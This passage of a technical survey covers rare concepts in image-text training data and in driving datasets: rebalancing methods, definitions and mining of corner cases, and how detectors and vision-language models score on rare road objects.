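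$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_c \left(\frac{t_c-n_c}{t_c} + \frac{1}{F_c}\right)$$

Here *m* is the number of concepts in the picture, *n*_c is how often the batch already contains concept *c*, *t*_c is the limit on how often it should appear, and *F*_c is how often it appears in the 20,480 candidates. A concept that has reached its limit adds nothing.

Suppose the limit is 10 for every concept. The batch has nine men and no snakes, and the candidates include 3,000 men and two snakes. A picture of a snake scores 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, a picture of a man scores about 0.1, and a picture of a man holding a snake scores 0.8. The method therefore picks the picture of the snake alone first.

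This raised accuracy to 7.5% on Let It Wag! and from 17.3% to 21.9% on ImageNet. But someone has to tag all the pictures first, and because training discards four-fifths of the candidates, it repeats the rest more often. The advantage shrank in a longer run that repeated some pairs up to 50 times.

Discarding pairs with badly matched captions helped even more. Random sampling from the best-matched 30% of pairs gave 10.7% accuracy on Let It Wag!, and batch balancing raised it to 12.7%. However, the filter was OpenAI's CLIP, which had already been trained on 400 million pairs.

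#### Balancing clusters

*Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* avoids the need for tags. The method, DynamiCS, sorts pictures into about 50,000 clusters by appearance. In each pass through the data, it draws a number of pictures from each cluster in proportion to

$$(\text{cluster size})^{0.2}$$

DynamiCS draws only about four times as many pictures from a cluster of a million as from a cluster of 1,000. It repeats pictures from small clusters if necessary and makes a new selection from large ones each time, so training still covers much of the large clusters' variety.

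The table compares DynamiCS with training on a fixed random half of the same data. Both models saw the same number of examples.

| Test | Random half | DynamiCS |
|---|---:|---:|
| Let It Wag! | 35.5% | 46.5% |
| ImageNet | 64.5% | 69.2% |
| Bird species | 50.7% | 65.2% |
| Flowers | 70.6% | 75.9% |
| Car models | 83.7% | 74.7% |
| Handwritten digits | 53.3% | 41.2% |

Most of the 11-point gain on Let It Wag! came from changing the cluster proportions. Making a new random selection in each pass, without changing the proportions, added only 0.7 points. Accuracy on car models dropped, probably because cars are common online and DynamiCS removed many of them.

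Making all the clusters equal was slightly worse than using the power of 0.2, even for rare concepts. In a shorter run, equal clusters scored 19.5% on Let It Wag!, compared with 20.2% for DynamiCS and 13.4% for random sampling.

Clusters can include rare concepts that nobody thought to list. But DynamiCS treats all pictures in a cluster alike, so it may show the model fewer night snakes if they share a large cluster with other snakes.

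Qwen3-VL's developers instead sampled prominent things more heavily than obscure ones. This makes sense for a chatbot if people mostly ask about well-known things, but it is the wrong choice for a tool that has to identify rare species.

### Generate the missing pictures

Generated pictures can add new examples of a concept instead of repeating existing ones. In *SynthCLIP*, Hammoud, Itani and colleagues (2024) trained CLIP entirely on generated captions and pictures. A language model wrote captions about concepts from MetaCLIP's list, and a balancing step removed some of the captions about common concepts. The image generator Stable Diffusion then drew a picture for each remaining caption. Generating all 30 million pictures took about 7,500 GPU hours, at 0.9 seconds per picture.

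Generated images were less useful than real ones. A model trained on 8.8 million generated image-text pairs scored 18.5% on ImageNet, while one trained on the same number of real pairs from CC-12M scored 33.6%. Training on 30 million generated pairs raised the score to 30.5%, and then training that model on the 8.8 million real pairs raised it to 37.9%. Generated data therefore works better as an addition to real data than as a replacement.

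The model trained on generated pictures did better, however, on ten classes whose names didn't appear in any CC-12M caption. It scored 60.0% on these classes, and the model trained on real pictures scored 44.2%, with 8.8 million training pairs for each model. This is encouraging, but ten classes are too few to say how large the benefit usually is.

The ten classes were missing from CC-12M's captions but probably not from the much larger web dataset used to train Stable Diffusion. Generated pictures can teach a model trained on less data only what the generator has already learned. Generators have drawn the wrong bird for "chuck-will's-widow" and failed to draw a night snake, and training on such pictures would teach a model the wrong appearance. Someone who knows the subject should check a few dozen pictures before generating thousands. If the pictures are wrong, using a more common name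 in the prompt may fix them.

Using several generators doesn't necessarily solve this problem, because generators that learned from similar web pictures may all lack the same concepts. *PolyGen* (Brusini, Sbrolli and colleagues, 2026) used four generators so that a model wouldn't learn the quirks of just one. With 500,000 pictures in total and one picture per caption from each generator, a combined score over many tests was 19.0% higher than with SynthCLIP's approach. But four pictures per caption from a single generator already gave a gain of 14.1%. The combined score also doesn't show whether rare classes improved.

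### Choosing a remedy

Trying a few synonyms for the concept's name takes minutes, so it is worth doing first. If accuracy rises sharply, the model had already learned the concept under another name.

If it doesn't, a linear probe can help locate the problem. The probe needs a few dozen labelled pictures of the rare class and of the classes it is confused with. If it can tell them apart, the problem is in matching the pictures to the right name. REAL-Linear is a good next step for CLIP, as long as the training data has enough pictures to retrieve. For a chatbot, fine-tuning on equal numbers of pictures per class can work very well, as it did for LLaVA on bird species. Search is more practical when the list of possible answers is very long or keeps changing.

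If the model recognised the class before fine-tuning but not afterwards, fine-tuning probably caused the failure. Oversampling is then the best first choice because it lowers accuracy on common classes only slightly.

A poor result from the probe suggests that the encoder itself needs more training, and how to train it depends on how many pictures are available. With several hundred varied pictures, showing them more often may be enough. Testing should also cover common classes, since Let It Wag! alone would not have revealed that DynamiCS made CLIP worse at recognising cars. With only a handful of pictures, the model will mostly memorise them if they are repeated. Generated pictures could add variety if an expert confirms that they show the right thing. Otherwise, someone will have to take new photographs.

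## Defining and collecting rare road objects for driving datasets

Driving datasets come from cameras on moving cars, which nearly always record ordinary traffic. Nobody can plan to come across an overturned lorry the way someone can find night snakes by going where they live. On the web, however, people are more likely to post a photo of an overturned lorry than of one driving normally.

A bigger fleet doesn't remove this long tail. *Dash2Sim* (2026) points out that each extra hour of driving adds mostly common scenes, so rare events cost more and more to collect. It lists four kinds of rarity, which often occur together: objects such as debris and animals, layouts such as temporary lane closures, behaviour such as driving on the wrong side of the road, and conditions such as snow or glare.

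### Object counts in nuScenes

*nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) introduced one of the most widely used driving datasets. The dataset has 1,000 20-second scenes from Boston and Singapore, with 3D boxes around objects from 23 classes. The counts below come from a data card, *NuScenes Dataset*, and cover 1.17 million boxes.

| Class | Boxes | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Car | 493,322 | 42.3% |
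| Adult pedestrian | 208,240 | 17.9% |
| Traffic cone | 97,959 | 8.4% |
| Truck | 88,519 | 7.6% |
| Bicycle | 11,859 | 1.0% |
| Debris | 3,016 | 0.26% |
| Animal | 787 | 0.07% |
| Wheelchair | 503 | 0.04% |
| Ambulance | 49 | 0.004% |

nuScenes has about 10,000 car boxes for every ambulance box. In KITTI, an older driving dataset, the ratio between the most and least common classes is only 36. Part of the difference comes from nuScenes having more detailed classes, because class counts can't reveal that ambulances are rare if every ambulance is labeled as a vehicle.

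There are far fewer distinct objects than boxes. Annotators labelled two frames per second, so an object that stays in view for a whole scene gets 40 boxes. The 49 ambulance boxes could come from as few as two ambulances, and the 787 animal boxes from as few as 20 animals. The imbalance on the road is probably even greater, because Caesar and colleagues picked the scenes by hand and looked for rare classes such as these.

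Tests also tend to leave out rare classes. The official nuScenes detection task drops classes with fewer than 10,000 boxes, so it doesn't score animals, debris or ambulances. *SalienDet* (2023) leaves out animals for the same reason. In *DrivIng* (2026), a newer dataset with 12 classes, animals are among the rarest, and the dusk recording has none, so it can't be used to test whether a detector recognises animals at dusk.

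### Three definitions of a corner case

Engineers call a rare or novel object or situation that matters for safe driving a *corner case*, but they disagree about the exact definition.

*Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Bolte, Bär and colleagues, 2019) defines a corner case as a relevant object in a relevant location that a modern driving system can't predict. An aircraft crossing the sky or a pedestrian behaving strangely far from the car's path may be unpredictable, but seldom matters for driving. The definition doesn't require rarity, so a pedestrian who unpredictably steps in front of the car is a corner case however often this happens. The proposed detector predicts the next video frame, compares it with the real one, and checks for large errors on relevant objects near the car's path.

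Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues (2021), in *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving*, keep this definition and sort corner cases into five levels, ordered by how complex they are to detect:

| Level | Examples |
|---|---|
| Pixel | Sunlight at the end of a tunnel overexposes the image, or a leaf lands on the windscreen |
| Domain | A car from continental Europe drives in Britain, or heavy snow falls |
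| Object | A bear stands in a residential street |
| Scene | A fallen tree blocks the road, or a demonstration fills it |
| Scenario | A person steps out from behind a parked trailer |

The levels make a useful checklist for collecting data, but some examples don't fit the definition well. For example, the scene level includes a rush-hour traffic jam, which is neither rare nor hard to predict.

*CODA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses two tests to choose pictures for a dataset of corner cases. The *risk* test is whether an object blocks, or is about to block, a path the car could take. The *novelty* test is whether the object falls outside the common classes of driving benchmarks or is an unusual example of one of them. The common classes come from SODA10M, another driving dataset: pedestrian, cyclist, car, truck, tram and tricycle.

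To compare the definitions, suppose a dog runs across a motorway, a person in a dinosaur costume stands on the pavement, and a tram on a test run crosses the road ahead in a city that has never had trams.

| Case | Bolte and colleagues | Breitenstein and colleagues | CODA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | Yes, if the system can't predict where it will run | Object level | Yes |
| Person in costume | No, unless they move unpredictably towards the car's path | Object level, if it counts at all | No, because there is no risk |
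| Tram | Probably not, because a tram on rails is easy to predict | Object level if the system has never seen a tram, otherwise scene level | No, because trams are on the list of common classes |

The detector that Bolte and colleagues propose treats only people, riders and six kinds of vehicle as relevant, so it would ignore a dog that meets their definition.

The tram is more worrying because a car trained only on recordings from that city might not recognise it, yet two of the three definitions would probably leave it out. CODA's list of common classes is the same for every model, so someone testing a particular model should replace the list with class counts from that model's training data.

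### Searching existing recordings

CODA's pictures come from KITTI, nuScenes and ONCE, a dataset of a million scenes from Chinese cities. KITTI and nuScenes already had labels for uncommon objects, which gave the researchers a list of candidates. For ONCE, they used the camera and lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances:

1. Remove the lidar points at ground level.
2. Group the remaining points into objects and draw a box around each one in the camera picture. Discard objects that are very small or far away.
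3. Use a segmentation network, which assigns every pixel to a class, to find the background. Discard boxes that mostly cover things like buildings and plants.
4. Run a detector trained on common road objects, and discard boxes that match its detections.
5. Have people check the remaining scenes and keep those with a real corner case.
6. Use CLIP to suggest a label for each object, have an annotator correct the labels and boxes, and have two others check the result.

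The automatic steps removed about 90% of the scenes. People then kept 1,057 of the remaining scenes, or about 0.1% of the original million. CODA combines these with 309 scenes from KITTI and 134 from nuScenes, for a total of 1,500 scenes and 5,937 labelled objects in 34 classes. Most of these objects are things like traffic cones and barriers. Cones count as novel because SODA10M has no class for them, although nuScenes has almost 98,000 boxes around cones.

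The true share of ONCE scenes with a corner case is probably higher than 0.1%, because the automatic steps miss many corner cases. Li and colleagues tested these steps on the KITTI pictures, which they had selected without using the steps. The steps found 45% of the large corner cases and 24% of the medium-sized ones, or 64% and 40% with a looser standard for matching boxes. A scene with a missed object could still be selected if the steps found something else in it.

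The method is also more likely to miss some objects than others. Removing ground-level points can remove a flat piece of metal, and if the detector in step 4 classifies a horse as a cyclist, the horse is removed too. Unusual objects that the detector doesn't detect are kept, so CODA is probably harder for similar detectors than a random sample of corner cases would be.

Researchers can also use text to find rare cases. *VLM-C4L* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) used an image-text model to search a larger version of CODA for images matching descriptions of glare and fog, and found 1,202 images of glare and 2,509 of fog. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) uses a language model to extract the things mentioned in written descriptions of driving scenes, then gives higher rarity scores to those mentioned in fewer descriptions.

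Text search finds only the objects someone thought to search for, and image-text models are least reliable on rare objects. Scores based on descriptions have the same reporting bias as caption counts.

### Staging objects

Researchers can also put an object on a road and film it. Lost and Found, an early dataset of this kind, shows small objects in staged scenes. Staging lets researchers choose the object, the distance and the light, but staging the most dangerous events isn't safe. *A-Eye* (Kowol, Bracke and Gottschalk, 2022) rules out creating corner cases on real roads for this reason.

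Staged data therefore tends to show harmless objects in quiet places. If the same few objects and roads keep appearing, a detector may learn to recognize those and still miss others. Fishyscapes, another dataset, avoids staging by pasting objects from the web into street photos. A detector trained on such pictures could learn to spot signs of pasting instead of the objects themselves.

### Mining fleet data

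A company with many cameras on the road can use an existing model to choose which recordings people review. *Beyond the Beep* (2026) describes a system that predicts collisions from dashcam videos from the company Nexar. Its first version learned from about 40,000 labelled videos and was unreliable on animal crossings, junctions at night and bad weather. The developers ran this version on millions of unlabelled drives, and people reviewed the clips it scored as risky. Together with a separate search for rare events, this increased the dataset to 178,500 labelled videos.

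The main bias comes from the first model. If it gives an animal crossing a low risk score, nobody reviews the clip, so the new data can contain too few of the events that the first model handled badly. The separate search was meant to fill this gap. Choosing clips by hard braking would have a similar bias, because it would miss any object that the driver didn't notice.

Combining many sources doesn't guarantee variety either. *A knowledge-augmented dataset of high-risk driving scenarios with LLM annotations* (2026) has 31,398 events from 20 sources of traffic recordings, but four of those sources supplied 74% of the events.

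Adding a random sample makes such biases easier to find. *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the nuScenes team chose 93,000 pictures for a companion dataset, nuImages. About 75% were pictures that a detector was uncertain about, with a focus on rare classes, bad weather and darkness. The other 25% were a uniform sample, which gives a fair estimate of how common each class was in the recordings.

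### Simulating and generating events

Kowol and colleagues had two people control the same car in CARLA, a driving simulator. One saw only the output of a segmentation network, while the other saw the normal picture and took over when the first was about to do something dangerous. The researchers saved the three seconds before each takeover as a corner case.

The researchers stopped the network's training early so that it would make more mistakes, and they found a corner case every 3.34 km on average. They compare this with one accident per 67,620 km for real autonomous vehicles. The comparison exaggerates the benefit, because many takeovers would not have ended in an accident.

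Corner cases collected this way reflect the weaknesses of one half-trained network. Adding them to the training data improved recognition of pedestrians in dangerous scenes, but adding other scenes with more pedestrians gave about three-quarters of that gain.

Simulated datasets also leave out what the simulator can't show well. For *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2026), annotators listed about 80 types of rare event, then dropped those that didn't suit the simulator, such as potholes, snow-covered roads and small debris. The 50 or so that remained were mostly about how road users behave. A simulated dataset can therefore contain very few rare objects even if it includes plenty of dangerous driving.

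*OpenLongTail* (2026) uses generated video, which can include rare objects such as overturned lorries, as extra training data for driving models. As with other generated pictures, someone has to check that these objects look right. Hu and colleagues also warn that what a model learns from simulated scenes may not carry over to real roads.

### How far a fleet has to drive

If cars meet an object once every 100,000 km on average, the distance needed for 1,000 encounters is

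$$1{,}000 \times 100{,}000\ \text{km} = 100\ \text{million km}$$

Collecting 1,000 examples of an object that appears once every 100,000 km would take, on average, 100 million km of driving. At 50 km/h, that is 2 million hours, or 228 years for one car driving non-stop. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving eight hours a day, would need 250 days. nuScenes drew its scenes from 242 km of driving, which would give a 0.24% chance of encountering the object at all.

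Automatic filters reduce how much of the recordings people have to watch, but not how far the fleet has to drive. A filter that keeps 0.1% of the recordings cuts viewing time from 2 million hours to 2,000. But if it misses half of the encounters, the fleet has to drive 200 million km to collect 1,000 of them.

Covering different settings takes even more driving. In nuScenes, 19.4% of the labelled frames show rain and 11.6% show night. If the fleet encountered rain and night at those rates, and rain, night and the object occurred independently, only about 23 of the 1,000 encounters would be on rainy nights. Collecting 1,000 encounters on rainy nights would take 4.4 billion km.

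### Datasets of 2025 and 2026

In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) present a dataset of rare events from the self-driving car company Waymo. They searched Waymo's recordings for 11 categories, including roadworks, cyclists, special vehicles and debris (a category that includes animals). Most of the search used rules based on automatic labels, such as a rule for finding cyclists losing control nearby, but they also used Google's Gemini model to search for certain rare objects.

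In a trial on 6.39 million miles (10.3 million km) of driving, the automatic search kept 6,888 miles, or 0.1%. People accepted about 30% of that, leaving 0.03% of the total. This share combines all the categories, so any one kind of object is much rarer, and it excludes whatever the search missed. An object encountered once every 100,000 km would have appeared about 100 times in the trial.

The finished dataset has 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each. Xu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate the rarity of scenes from several driving datasets, and their dataset scored highest for rarity. This check isn't fully independent, since Gemini also helped choose some of the scenes. The labels give the type of event and rate different paths the car could take, so the dataset is better suited to testing driving decisions than whether a model can name an object.

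Several datasets from 2026 use other rules. *nuReasoning* (2026) scores clips automatically for rarity and risk, then has experts check the best candidates. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) introduces KITScenes LongTail, collected over two years. *DriveWAM* (2026) uses an image-text model to give clips tags such as "animal on road", and treats a tag as rare if it applies to fewer than 1% of the test clips.

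| Dataset | Selection rule | Size |
|---|---|---|
| CODA | Risk and novelty | 1,500 pictures |
| WOD-E2E | Search for 11 categories, then human review | 4,021 segments of 20 seconds |
| nuReasoning | Automatic score from 1 to 10, then expert review | 20,000 clips of 30 seconds |
| KITScenes LongTail | Bad weather, roadworks, closures, accidents and less common manoeuvres | 1,000 scenarios of 9 seconds |
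| DriveWAM test set | Up to 30 clips for each rare tag, plus ordinary clips | 1,000 clips |
| *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* test set | Things that few descriptions mention, then manual checks | 1,000 scenes |

"Rare" means very different things in these datasets. KITScenes LongTail counts night driving as part of the long tail because 88% of its scenarios take place during the day, whereas Waymo drew its whole selection from 0.03% of its driving.

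The mix of events within a dataset also depends on how people chose them. Roadworks make up a large share of nuReasoning, so a model could get a good overall score mainly by handling roadworks well. The researchers say that the mix doesn't reflect how often these events occur in everyday driving. Estimating how often a car would fail on the road therefore also requires the natural rate of each event, which has to come from unfiltered recordings.

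## Measuring how well driving systems detect rare objects

A driving system has to find objects as well as name them. Programs called detectors draw a box around each object they find, give it a class name and attach a confidence score. Testers compare these boxes with ones that people have drawn.

### How detection is scored

A detector's box counts as correct if it has the right class and is close enough to a labelled box. For images, the usual measure of closeness is *intersection over union* (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The nuScenes test instead uses the distance between the boxes' centres.

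For a detector, precision is the share of its boxes that are correct, and *recall* is the share of labelled objects that it finds. *Average precision* (AP) combines the two for one class. Suppose a test has four strollers and the detector draws five "stroller" boxes. In order of confidence, they are right, wrong, right, wrong and wrong. Precision is 1/1 when the detector finds its first stroller and 2/3 when it finds its second. The other two strollers add nothing, so

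$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{1}{1}+\frac{2}{3}\right) \approx 0.42$$

nuScenes averages AP over distance limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. *Average recall* (AR) is recall averaged over several IoU limits, and it ignores false alarms. The scores below run from 0 to 100.

### What the usual average leaves out

*Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion* (Ma, Peri and colleagues, 2023) trained detectors on 18 nuScenes classes instead of the official ten. CenterPoint, a lidar detector from 2021, had a mean average precision of 64.8 on the ten classes and 39.2 on the 18.

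The official test also merges adults, children, construction workers and police officers into one "pedestrian" class. CenterPoint scored 88.4 on pedestrians, but with separate classes it scored 86.3 on adults and 0.1 on children. Labeling a detected child "adult" counts as a mistake, so the low score doesn't mean that CenterPoint fails to detect nearly every child. The mislabeling still matters because children are more likely than adults to run into the road.

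A later version of the study includes detectors from 2025 and 2026. The table gives mean AP for classes with different numbers of labelled boxes.

| Detector | Sensors | Over 50,000 | 5,000 to 50,000 | Under 5,000 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DenseBEV (2026) | Camera | 54.9 | 33.1 | 4.7 |
| CenterPoint (2021) | Lidar | 76.4 | 43.1 | 3.5 |
| FSHNet (2025) | Lidar | 79.2 | 47.6 | 3.3 |
| CCF (2026) | Both | 79.8 | 56.2 | 9.2 |
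| FOMO-3D (2025) | Both | 79.9 | 59.6 | 27.6 |
| MMLF | Both | 80.7 | 64.0 | 29.2 |

MMLF is Ma and colleagues' own method. The best five detectors are within 5 points of each other on common classes but differ by up to 26 points on rare ones. *Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection* (2022) found that lidar detectors that did well on common classes tended to do well on rare ones too. This doesn't always hold, since FSHNet beat CenterPoint on common classes but did no better on rare ones.

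### Finding objects that have no class name

A detector with ten class names can't correctly name a mattress on the road, but it could still draw a box around it. Li and colleagues' main score on CODA therefore ignores class names. They measured recall because precision would have been misleading. CODA labels only some of the objects in each picture, so a correct box around an unlabelled car would have counted as a false alarm.

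These are some of their 2022 results. BDD100K and Waymo are driving datasets, like SODA10M, and "own test" means test pictures from the dataset the detector was trained on.

| Detector | Training data | AR, own test | AR, all of CODA | AR, common classes | AR, novel classes |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| RetinaNet | BDD100K | 40.4 | 12.8 | 27.5 | 9.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | SODA10M | 46.9 | 6.8 | 23.9 | – |
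| ORE | SODA10M | 59.7 | 8.3 | 18.5 | 3.4 |
| Sparse R-CNN | Waymo | 49.8 | 10.1 | 29.5 | 7.6 |
| Cascade Swin | Waymo | 49.0 | 5.4 | 21.8 | 4.3 |

RetinaNet had the highest score of any detector on CODA, at 12.8. ORE is an "open-world" detector, which can label a box "unknown". It found slightly more objects overall than Faster R-CNN, on which it is based, but fewer from the common classes.

Novelty is only one reason for the low scores. Recall also fell sharply on common classes, partly because CODA's pictures come from different places and show unusual cars and pedestrians. The scoring is also strict. The best score rises to 25.2 if a box only has to reach an IoU of 0.5, and a box that rough may be enough to make a car brake.

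Detectors can also raise their recall by drawing more boxes. When trained on SODA10M, RetinaNet drew 86 boxes per picture and scored 11.9, while another detector, Cascade R-CNN, drew 21 and scored 8.3. When each was limited to ten boxes, they scored 5.4 and 5.5. A recall figure should therefore come with a limit on the number of boxes or a count of false alarms, since unnecessary braking is also dangerous.

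Anomaly detectors flag anything that doesn't resemble normal traffic. Li and colleagues tested two on CODA's KITTI images. One rebuilds a scene from its memory of normal examples, and the other generates an image from the classes it recognises and compares that image with the real one. The first detected 22% of the large corner cases and the second 18%, compared with 8% for Faster R-CNN.

#### Detectors that take descriptions

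Newer open-world detectors learn from pictures and text, so they can look for objects that aren't on any driving dataset's list of classes. *OpenAD* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested them on 2,000 scenes with 206 object classes, including open manholes and loose wires. To count as correct, a predicted box had to be in the right place and have a name close in meaning to the right one. The table shows average recall (AR) on the scenes from nuScenes.

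| Detector | Classes in nuScenes training data | Other classes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Co-DETR, trained on nuScenes | 45.4 | 0.0 |
| YOLO-World v2, open-world | 18.7 | 10.2 |
| Both combined | 46.7 | 10.1 |

Co-DETR's score of zero on new classes is almost guaranteed because it has no labels for them, though it may still have drawn boxes around some of those objects. The result of combining it with YOLO-World is more informative, since the combination detected new classes nearly as well as YOLO-World without losing accuracy on familiar ones. Open-world detectors also produced many false detections, such as boxes around the sky.

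### Does accuracy follow frequency on the road?

The table compares the nuScenes box counts given earlier with AP from Ma and colleagues, for the six classes that appear in both.

| Class | Boxes | CenterPoint | MMLF |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Car | 493,322 | 88.1 | 88.5 |
| Adult | 208,240 | 86.3 | 89.2 |
| Traffic cone | 97,959 | 72.7 | 82.3 |
| Truck | 88,519 | 62.7 | 68.1 |
| Bicycle | 11,859 | 48.5 | 77.3 |
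| Debris | 3,016 | 4.3 | 11.4 |

CenterPoint's scores follow frequency closely. A fitted line rises by 37 points per tenfold increase in boxes, or 26 points excluding debris, compared with 6 to 11 points for the CLIP models. For MMLF, the line rises by 30 points with debris but only 8 without it, and bicycles score higher than trucks even though they have about a seventh as many boxes. Six classes are too few to establish a general slope, but scores tend to rise with frequency, as they do for web images.

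Results from another dataset, Argoverse 2, also fit this pattern. CenterPoint scored 30.2 on its rarest group of classes, compared with 3.5 on nuScenes. Ma and colleagues think this is because Argoverse 2 has more examples of each rare class.

Part of the gap comes from AP itself, which can drop when a test contains fewer strollers, even if the detector is equally good at telling strollers from adults. Suppose a detector finds 80% of strollers and mistakes 1% of adults for strollers. In a test with 10,000 adults and 1,000 strollers, it draws 800 correct stroller boxes and 100 wrong ones, so its precision is 89%. With the same 10,000 adults but only 50 strollers, it draws 40 correct boxes and 100 wrong ones, so its precision is 29%.

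#### Size, distance and laser returns

Rare objects on the road are often small, and small or distant objects reflect few laser pulses. *Vision and Language* (2026) describes COOOL, a dashcam benchmark in which many hazards are smaller than 50 by 50 pixels or indistinct when a driver starts to react.

Ma and colleagues split their results at a distance of 30 metres. They also divided the objects in each class into two halves, one with fewer laser returns and one with more. These are CenterPoint's scores:

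| Class | Near | Far | Fewer returns | More returns |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Adult | 87.4 | 57.8 | 74.5 | 89.6 |
| Bicycle | 54.7 | 3.4 | 16.4 | 67.6 |
| Traffic cone | 75.7 | – | 56.3 | 83.7 |
| Stroller | 4.3 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 4.2 |
| Child | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Police officer | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

Distance greatly affects the scores for bicycles, but it can't explain why strollers and children score very low even nearby. Size can't be the whole explanation either, because traffic cones are small and score well. Police officers are about as large as other adults, yet CenterPoint scores 0.3 on nearby officers and 87.4 on nearby adults. Lidar measures shape, and officers have nearly the same shape as other adults, so the detector has little basis for assigning the rarer label.

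MMLF uses a camera, which can capture the uniform. It scores 63.9 on construction workers, a class with 5,000 to 50,000 boxes, and 16.1 on police officers, a class with fewer than 5,000. This comparison largely controls for size and suggests that frequency matters, but high-visibility clothing may also be easier to recognise than a police uniform. A better test would be to remove most of the construction workers from the training data and measure how far their score falls.

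### Image-text models on corner cases

A model that describes a scene in words isn't limited to a list of classes. *Automated Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models on Self-driving Corner Cases* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced CODA-LM, which adds written descriptions and driving advice to 9,768 CODA scenes. In one task, a red box marks an object, and the model must describe it and explain how it affects driving. GPT-4 compares the answer with a reference text and scores it from 1 to 10, and the researchers multiply the score by ten.

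GPT-4V scored 56.3 on this task. Its lowest score was 40.6, on vulnerable road users, a group that includes pedestrians and cyclists. CODA-VLM, an 8-billion-parameter model that the researchers trained on the other CODA-LM scenes, scored 77.7. Because the red box marks the object, this task doesn't test whether a model would have noticed it.

By September 2024, a system in a challenge based on CODA-LM had reached 83% on perception and 74% on driving advice, according to an updated version of *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023).

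Video is harder than still images. In *Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving*, Manalu, Hoang and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models on 1,709 dashcam clips of crashes, near misses and other unusual events. Each model received 16 frames per clip, about two per second. Another language model judged whether each answer correctly identified the cause, the road users involved and the timing.

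| Request | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---:|---:|
| What is unusual? | 20.0% | 32.4% |
| What is dangerous? | 36.9% | 35.3% |
| Describe the frames in detail | 31.2% | 29.8% |
| Is there an unusual or dangerous event, and why? | 46.5% | 39.6% |

The 46.5% was the highest score of any model. For the last request, GPT-5 labeled 97.8% of clips as containing an event, but every clip contained one, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. Adding clips without events would show how often a model raises false alarms.

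Models trained for driving weren't consistently better, and showing models only the frames around the event didn't help much. Some models described vehicles that weren't there. Models stronger than GPT-5 now exist, so these scores probably understate what the best current systems can do. The benchmark doesn't include how often each kind of event appears in training data, so it can't show whether the rarest events are the hardest.

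### Remedies for driving

#### Combining camera and lidar

Lidar locates objects precisely, while a camera is better at telling what they are. MMLF combines a separate detector for each:

1. The lidar detector draws boxes in three dimensions, and the camera detector draws boxes in the picture.
2. The program projects the lidar boxes onto the picture and matches boxes that overlap enough.
3. If two matched boxes have different names, it keeps the camera's name and the lidar's position.
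4. If the names agree, it combines the confidence scores.
5. It discards camera boxes without a match and multiplies the confidence of unmatched lidar boxes by 0.4.

For a class *c*, the combined score in step 4 is proportional to

$$\frac{p(c \mid \text{camera}) \times p(c \mid \text{lidar})}{p(c)}$$

Both detectors' scores already reflect how common the class is, so dividing by *p*(*c*) avoids counting this twice. In practice, the researchers chose the value of *p*(*c*) that gave the best AP on validation data.

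On the rarest nuScenes classes, the camera detector brought the largest gain:

| Change | AP on rare classes |
|---|---:|
| CenterPoint alone | 3.5 |
| Add broader class labels | 4.3 |
| Add a camera detector | 16.9 |
| Train the camera detector on more data | 23.5 |
| Put the two detectors' scores on the same scale | 27.1 |
| Combine the scores with the formula | 29.2 |

Using separate detectors lets the camera detector learn from ordinary labelled pictures, which are much easier to get than matching camera and lidar recordings. When Ma and colleagues replaced the camera detector's boxes with perfect ones, AP on rare classes rose to 73.6, compared with 85.9 on common classes. The lidar detector had therefore located most of the rare objects, and better camera recognition could still improve the result greatly.

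The method can't recover an object that lidar misses, because step 5 discards the camera's box. Xia and colleagues give cables and nails on the road as examples of things that lidar alone can't detect. MMLF is also slow, taking 360 milliseconds per scene even with both detectors running at once. A car at 50 km/h travels 5 metres in that time.

#### Grouping classes in a hierarchy

The "broader class labels" in the table mark a child as a pedestrian and an object too, so the detector can learn from examples of adults what people look like in general. Adding these labels raised CenterPoint's mean AP by 1.2 points over all classes but by only 0.8 on rare ones. It lowered the rare-class AP of PointPillars, another lidar detector, from 3.4 to 2.9.

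A hierarchy is more useful for understanding mistakes. If confusing a child with another kind of pedestrian doesn't count as a false alarm, MMLF's AP for children rises from 32.1 to 44.7. Much of the remaining error must have other causes, such as failing to detect children or mistaking other objects for them.

#### Mining and replaying corner cases

Hu and colleagues trained detectors further on the pictures of glare and fog they had found in CODA. To keep the detectors accurate on ordinary traffic, they used a technique called replay, mixing 10,000 Waymo pictures into the training data. For Sparse R-CNN, AP rose from 14.6 to 32.5 in glare and from 16.7 to 30.7 in fog, while AP on ordinary Waymo pictures fell by 1.7 points.

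The image-text model that selected and divided the pictures accounted for only a small part of this gain. Further training with the glare pictures divided at random raised AP to 20.4. Adding altered copies, such as ones with different brightness or blur, raised it to 29.7, and the full method added another 2.8 points. These results concern difficult conditions, so they don't show that replay would help with rare objects such as strollers.

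#### Adding artificial examples

Another approach copies rare objects from one recording and pastes them into others. Ma and colleagues report that this helps with moderately common classes, such as bicycles and construction vehicles, but not much with debris or strollers. Pasting the same few strollers into new streets shows a detector more settings but no new kinds of stroller. Simulated objects could add that variety, although in Kowol and colleagues' simulator, other scenes with more pedestrians produced most of the gain that corner cases did.

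#### Treating anything solid as an obstacle

A driving system can avoid a fallen crate without identifying it. Li and colleagues used this principle to find candidates for CODA. Their procedure groups laser points into objects without classifying them, then uses the camera image to discard background and common road objects. On large corner cases in the KITTI images, the full procedure had 45% recall, about twice that of the better of two anomaly detectors.

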